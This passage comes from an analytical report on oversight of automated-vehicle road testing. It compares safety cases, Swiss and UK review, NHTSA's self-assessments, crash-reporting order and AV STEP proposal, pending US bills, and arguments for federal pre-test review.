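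Supporters of safety cases can reply that the developer knows its software best, and that a written argument gives an independent reviewer something specific to challenge. If the company claims that its operators respond in time, the reviewer can ask how it knows, at what speeds this holds, and whether it tested them with unexpected failures. A regulator's checklist would not avoid the problem, because the company would still supply most of the answers.

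The Las Vegas shuttle case shows that an independent reviewer who reads only the company's description can miss a problem that would be obvious from inside the vehicle. Keolis told NHTSA in its application that a trained attendant would always be in a position to take control. NHTSA was independent and could have refused the import, but it approved it. The attendant turned out to be unable to reach the controller in time.

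Swiss officials are better placed to find such a problem because they normally inspect the vehicle and can demand the trial data. An inspection might still miss problems that develop later, such as operators who gradually stop looking to the side. To find those, FEDRO would have to check the data during the trial, for example by comparing the attendants' takeovers with the failures the vehicle recorded. It is unclear how often it does this. FEDRO also supports the pilots it authorises and wants to promote Switzerland as a place for research, which could make it reluctant to stop a pilot.

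In the UK, the insurer is probably the outside party with the most power over a trial. Driving without insurance is illegal, so an insurer that finds the safety case unconvincing can prevent the trial by refusing cover. The code gives local authorities no power to prevent a trial. The insurer also has its own money at stake, but it can accept a poorly supervised trial and charge more for it, and nobody else may ever see its assessment.

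The objection therefore applies strongly to a safety case that only its author has examined, but less so where a reviewer can inspect the vehicle, examine the records and refuse permission. Britain could add such a review without writing detailed rules for every kind of vehicle. It could require companies to submit the full safety case to an independent assessor before testing with a safety driver, and to update it after each incident. The assessor could then compare the company's predictions with what happened on the road.

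## Federal oversight of testing in the United States

The US federal government does not require a safety case or a vehicle inspection before a public-road test if the car meets ordinary vehicle standards, as Uber's did in Tempe. Britain, by contrast, expects companies to write a safety case before a trial, and Swiss officials normally inspect the vehicle. The NTSB notes on its website that no federal requirements exist for managing the safety risks of public-road tests. NHTSA relies mainly on documents that companies submit voluntarily and on crash reports that they must file.

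### Voluntary self-assessments

In 2017 NHTSA invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment, a report on how they approach 12 areas of safety, such as how the system detects and responds to objects. The NTSB complained that NHTSA's guidance contained little on how to achieve these safety goals, including how to train operators and make sure they did their job. NHTSA only encouraged companies to consider whether driver monitoring was "reasonable and appropriate".

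When the NTSB finished its Tempe report in late 2019, 16 manufacturers and developers had submitted a self-assessment. California had approved 62 permits for tests with an operator on board by 28 January 2019. Even if all 16 companies held one of those permits, about three-quarters of the permit holders had not submitted a self-assessment. The comparison is rough, because the two counts are about ten months apart and some of the 16 may not have tested in California. But it suggests that most developers would complete a permit application required by law, while few would write a voluntary report.

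Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, said some of the reports had a good amount of detail while others "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). NHTSA did not publish evaluations of the reports, so a company that disclosed its weaknesses risked bad publicity for little benefit.

### The NTSB's two recommendations to NHTSA

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require self-assessments from anyone testing a developmental ADS on public roads (H-19-47). It also asked NHTSA to evaluate the reports continually and determine whether each plan had appropriate safeguards, including "adequate monitoring of vehicle operator engagement" (H-19-48).

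The NTSB accepted that a safety standard for finished systems would be hard to write, partly because there is no standard measure of how well an ADS perceives the road. But it thought a framework for tests was feasible, because NHTSA could judge a company's safeguards as a whole without such a measure. State officials, who often lack the means to assess a developer's plan, could then use NHTSA's evaluation.

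The evaluation would have to continue during testing to catch a problem like Uber's, because a plan written beforehand could not show how rarely supervisors would watch the cabin video.

Federal law requires the Department of Transportation to answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing but not to carry them out. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety* notes that many refusals concern cost, because federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule and the NTSB does not have to.

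NHTSA (2020) replied in March 2020, and the self-assessments remained voluntary. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB again asked for a requirement that companies provide safety-critical information on developmental systems and that this information be evaluated. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page on its investigations, still describes the self-assessment reports as voluntary, unevaluated and of very limited benefit. NHTSA has therefore not done what either recommendation asked, though it is unclear whether the NTSB has formally closed them.

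### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's main compulsory source of information about tests is its Standing General Order on crash reporting, first issued in June 2021. The agency can legally require any person to file reports or answer specific questions in support of its safety work. It serves the order on named companies, including vehicle manufacturers, ADS suppliers and the companies that run the vehicles. A company must report only after it is served, so a new developer that the agency has not noticed could test without having to report anything.

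The deadline depends on how serious the crash is. These are the current rules for vehicles with an ADS:

| Deadline | Crashes covered |
|---|---|
| Five calendar days after the company learns of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs a tow |
| The 15th of the following month | Property damage will probably exceed $1,000, or the damage is smaller but the test vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object |

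A company must report alleged crashes as well as confirmed ones, so a passenger's complaint or a news article can trigger the reporting deadline. A crash can be reportable even if the company's vehicle didn't touch anything. For example, when a test car brakes suddenly and the two cars behind it collide, the company must report the crash if someone alleges that the braking contributed to it. Failing to report on time, fully and truthfully can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

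NHTSA last revised the order in 2025. Sidley notes that some had expected the new administration to repeal it, but NHTSA kept its structure and eased some of the duties. The revision extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. The extra days probably matter little, since NHTSA opened its Avride investigation five months after the Dallas service began. The order's expiry could matter more. It runs for three years from April 2025, and if NHTSA doesn't renew it, companies will have to report crashes only in states that require it, such as California.

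NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three entries: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD), and the written description of the crash. To withhold any of the description, a company must bracket the specific words and justify the request, which NHTSA can refuse. The agency tells companies to keep these claims narrow. Tesla nevertheless withheld its descriptions of the Austin crashes, which suggests that NHTSA had not enforced this advice strictly.

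### What the order would have caught

Most of the cases in earlier sections happened before the order existed or outside the United States. Applying the current rules to them shows which kinds of failure NHTSA would hear about.

| Event | Report required? |
|---|---|
| The Uber crash in Tempe | Yes, within five days |
| The truck that backed into the Las Vegas shuttle | Only if the damage was likely to exceed $1,000, because the truck struck the shuttle |
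| The passenger's fall in Columbus | Apparently not, because the shuttle hit nothing |
| A manual-mode crash like the one in Whitby | Not if automation had been off for more than 30 seconds |
| An operator misses a failure and nobody is in the way | No |

The order does not cover incidents like the one in Columbus. It defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property, so a passenger's fall when a shuttle brakes hard does not count, even if the passenger goes to hospital. NHTSA could act in Columbus only because the shuttles were imports that did not comply with federal safety standards.

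The gap shown in the last row of the table matters most for supervision, and no other part of the order fills it. The order does not require companies to report mileage, takeovers, operators' hours or how often they check their cabin video. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA describes the crash reports as a primary source of information about potential defects, which is a narrower purpose than checking whether a test is well run.

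### Defects and recalls in a test fleet

NHTSA's authority covers prototypes, so a developer has the same duty as any manufacturer to recall a vehicle with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. The agency can investigate without waiting for a certain number of crashes, and the order states that the agency will also consider incidents without a collision. Avride's recall shows that the process can work for a supervised fleet.

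A recall is simpler for a test fleet than for privately owned cars. The company usually owns every vehicle and can install new software overnight, so the recall mostly puts the problem and the remedy on the public record. It can also give NHTSA a reason to check later whether the remedy worked.

The idea of a defect is harder to apply to a prototype because its developers expect it to make mistakes during testing. Whether a mistake poses an unreasonable risk depends partly on how well the operator can catch it. The sudden sideways movements of Avride's vehicles are a strong case for calling the software defective. If a vehicle had instead drifted slowly and a tired operator had missed it, the company could have blamed the operator. NHTSA can order changes to vehicles and equipment, but it cannot treat an exhausting shift as a vehicle defect.

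### The AV STEP proposal

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP), which would have let it examine companies before and during their operations. Participation would have been voluntary and open to vehicle manufacturers, ADS developers, fleet operators and system integrators, according to Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025).

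An applicant would first have obtained an independent assessment of its safety processes. According to NTEA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a truck-equipment association's summary of the proposal, the assessor would have examined, among other things, the company's safety case and whether the company followed industry standards. NHTSA would then have set the terms of participation based on the application. Once admitted, the company would have had to report periodically and after certain events.

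NHTSA could have used such terms to address supervision, for instance by requiring two people in each car during early tests or regular evidence that operators were watching the road. The independent assessment would also have addressed the main weakness of the self-assessments, which is that only the company judges its own work.

The main benefit of joining the programme was a new route to exemptions from federal vehicle standards. FleetOwner reported that the programme would have its own exemption process for all classes of vehicle, including commercial fleets. Such exemptions would have appealed to a company whose robotaxi has no steering wheel. A developer like Uber, which added sensors to a production Volvo, already met the standards and had much less reason to accept extra reporting. The programme might therefore have missed many of the early prototypes that depend most on their operators.

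NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, citing a reassessment, the public comments and its progress on other work. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA had wanted to oversee a substantial share of automated driving, but the comments persuaded it that few companies would join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, thought the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits for most applicants. Companies also disagreed about whether federal or state oversight was better, and some commenters were concerned about relying on independent assessors.

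The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, had asked NHTSA to make AV STEP mandatory. Low participation is a good reason to drop a voluntary programme, but it would not be a reason to drop a mandatory one. Concerns about the assessors would apply either way, because a developer that chooses and pays its own assessor can look for a lenient one.

### Federal rules and bills in 2025 and 2026

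NHTSA is now working on a different kind of rule. It plans to identify "behavioral competencies" that an ADS must have, along with objective, repeatable tests for them, according to its entry on the federal regulatory agenda, published by OMB, the White House budget office. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wants to finish the requirements before the president's term ends in January 2029. The agency will first ask for public comment.

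Objective tests would let a manufacturer know for certain whether its vehicle complied, as Morrison wants. They would probably do less for supervised road testing. The agenda entry refers to areas where the ADS would be the sole driver, and companies put operators in prototypes because the software is not ready for that. Requiring every prototype to pass the tests for finished vehicles would stop most road testing, while exempting prototypes would leave their supervision unchanged. It is unclear how NHTSA will treat prototypes.

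Most of NHTSA's other proposals would remove equipment requirements for vehicles that no human will drive. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) lists four between March and June, including one to drop the requirement for a brake pedal. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* describes a fifth, on lighting, which was open for comment until 26 November. The brake proposal would keep the existing stopping distances, but NHTSA treats whether the software brakes at the right moment as a separate question, so a car could pass the brake test and still hit a stopped vehicle.

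Congress was considering several bills in 2026. None of the first three in the table had become law by the end of June.

| Bill | What it would do | Relevance to testing |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | Direct NHTSA to write safety rules for ADS, and let developers remove manual controls | Depends on the rules NHTSA writes |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Set federal safety rules for commercial automated vehicles | Could override some state rules, mainly for trucks |
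| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act | Give NHTSA one year to decide on each exemption request | Affects only vehicles that need an exemption |
| Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act | Give federal standards priority over state injury claims | Little until a federal ADS standard exists |

The BUILD America 250 Act had gone furthest; a House committee approved it in late May. It would require companies to report incidents and to keep a human operator on automated school buses and on vehicles carrying hazardous materials. It would also let the federal truck regulator override certain state rules, which might affect California's limits on working hours for people who test heavy trucks, depending on which rules the regulator chose. The bill does not direct NHTSA to write similar rules for robotaxis, which the SELF DRIVE Act covers.

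The fourth bill concerns companies' liability after a crash. According to The Trucker's *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*, the American Trucking Associations supports it because juries can now find a company liable even if its vehicle met every federal standard. If Congress passed the bill and NHTSA later adopted an ADS standard, a company might use its compliance to defeat a claim that it should have taken more care. Injured people would then be less able to enforce good practice through lawsuits, and this loss would matter more where regulators do not review tests in advance.

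Two other measures could eventually influence testing. NHTSA officials said in March 2026 that they would seek comments on new guidance about remote assistance, though guidance is not binding. In June, with US support, a United Nations forum approved a global regulation for automated driving systems, according to Covington. It will have no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking.

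### Should NHTSA review tests before they begin?

The National Safety Council argued in its comments on AV STEP that unproven technology "should not be able to operate on public roads" where conditions are unpredictable. Robotaxi passengers can decline a ride, but Elaine Herzberg had no say in whether Uber tested on Mill Avenue. Nobody asks other road users before a newly licensed 16-year-old drives past them either, but the state tests the teenager first. Since a developer cannot obtain consent from everyone its cars will pass, someone has to accept the risk on their behalf, and a public agency has a better claim to do that than a company that profits from the test.

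Delay is the most serious objection to requiring federal approval before each new test. Zoox, which makes a robotaxi without manual controls, applied to NHTSA in September 2025 for an exemption that would let it charge for rides. NHTSA had not decided by the end of June 2026, nine months later. A large company could survive waiting that long before every test, but a start-up could run out of money.

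Delay can also lead to deaths if the technology ends up safer than human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars may already be safer, judging by the crash rates that Teoh and colleagues estimated. If a finished system would prevent 100 deaths a year, a review that postponed it by three months would result in about 25 more deaths, far more than any test crash has caused.

This calculation assumes that the whole programme stops during the review. A developer can continue with simulation and track tests while it waits, and a regulator could let existing tests continue while it considered new routes or higher speeds. Crashes cause delays too. Uber kept its cars off public roads for nine months after the Tempe crash, about as long as Zoox had waited.

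Opponents also doubt that NHTSA has the expertise to judge fast-changing software. The doubt is reasonable, and a poor review can give false reassurance, as NHTSA's approval of the Las Vegas shuttle did. But an official does not need expertise in machine learning to ask many of the questions about supervision, such as how many people will be in the car, how long they will work, whether the car's original emergency braking stays on, and who watches the cabin video.

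The workload depends on how thorough the review is. NHTSA once expected to spend up to ten hours on each application to import an automated vehicle. At ten hours each, reviewing 62 developers, the number of permits California had approved as of January 2019, would take 620 hours, or about four months of work for one person. Spending a hundred hours on each, enough to examine records and visit some of the companies, would occupy three or four people for a year. Checking the plans again after major changes would take more time.

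A federal review could also save work for companies and states. Some companies told NHTSA they wanted one national programme instead of different rules in each state, and the NTSB hoped states would use federal evaluations in their own decisions. But if Congress replaced state permits with a federal review, a company that NHTSA had wrongly approved could test anywhere in the country. California would also lose the power to suspend a company's permit, which it used against Pony.ai.
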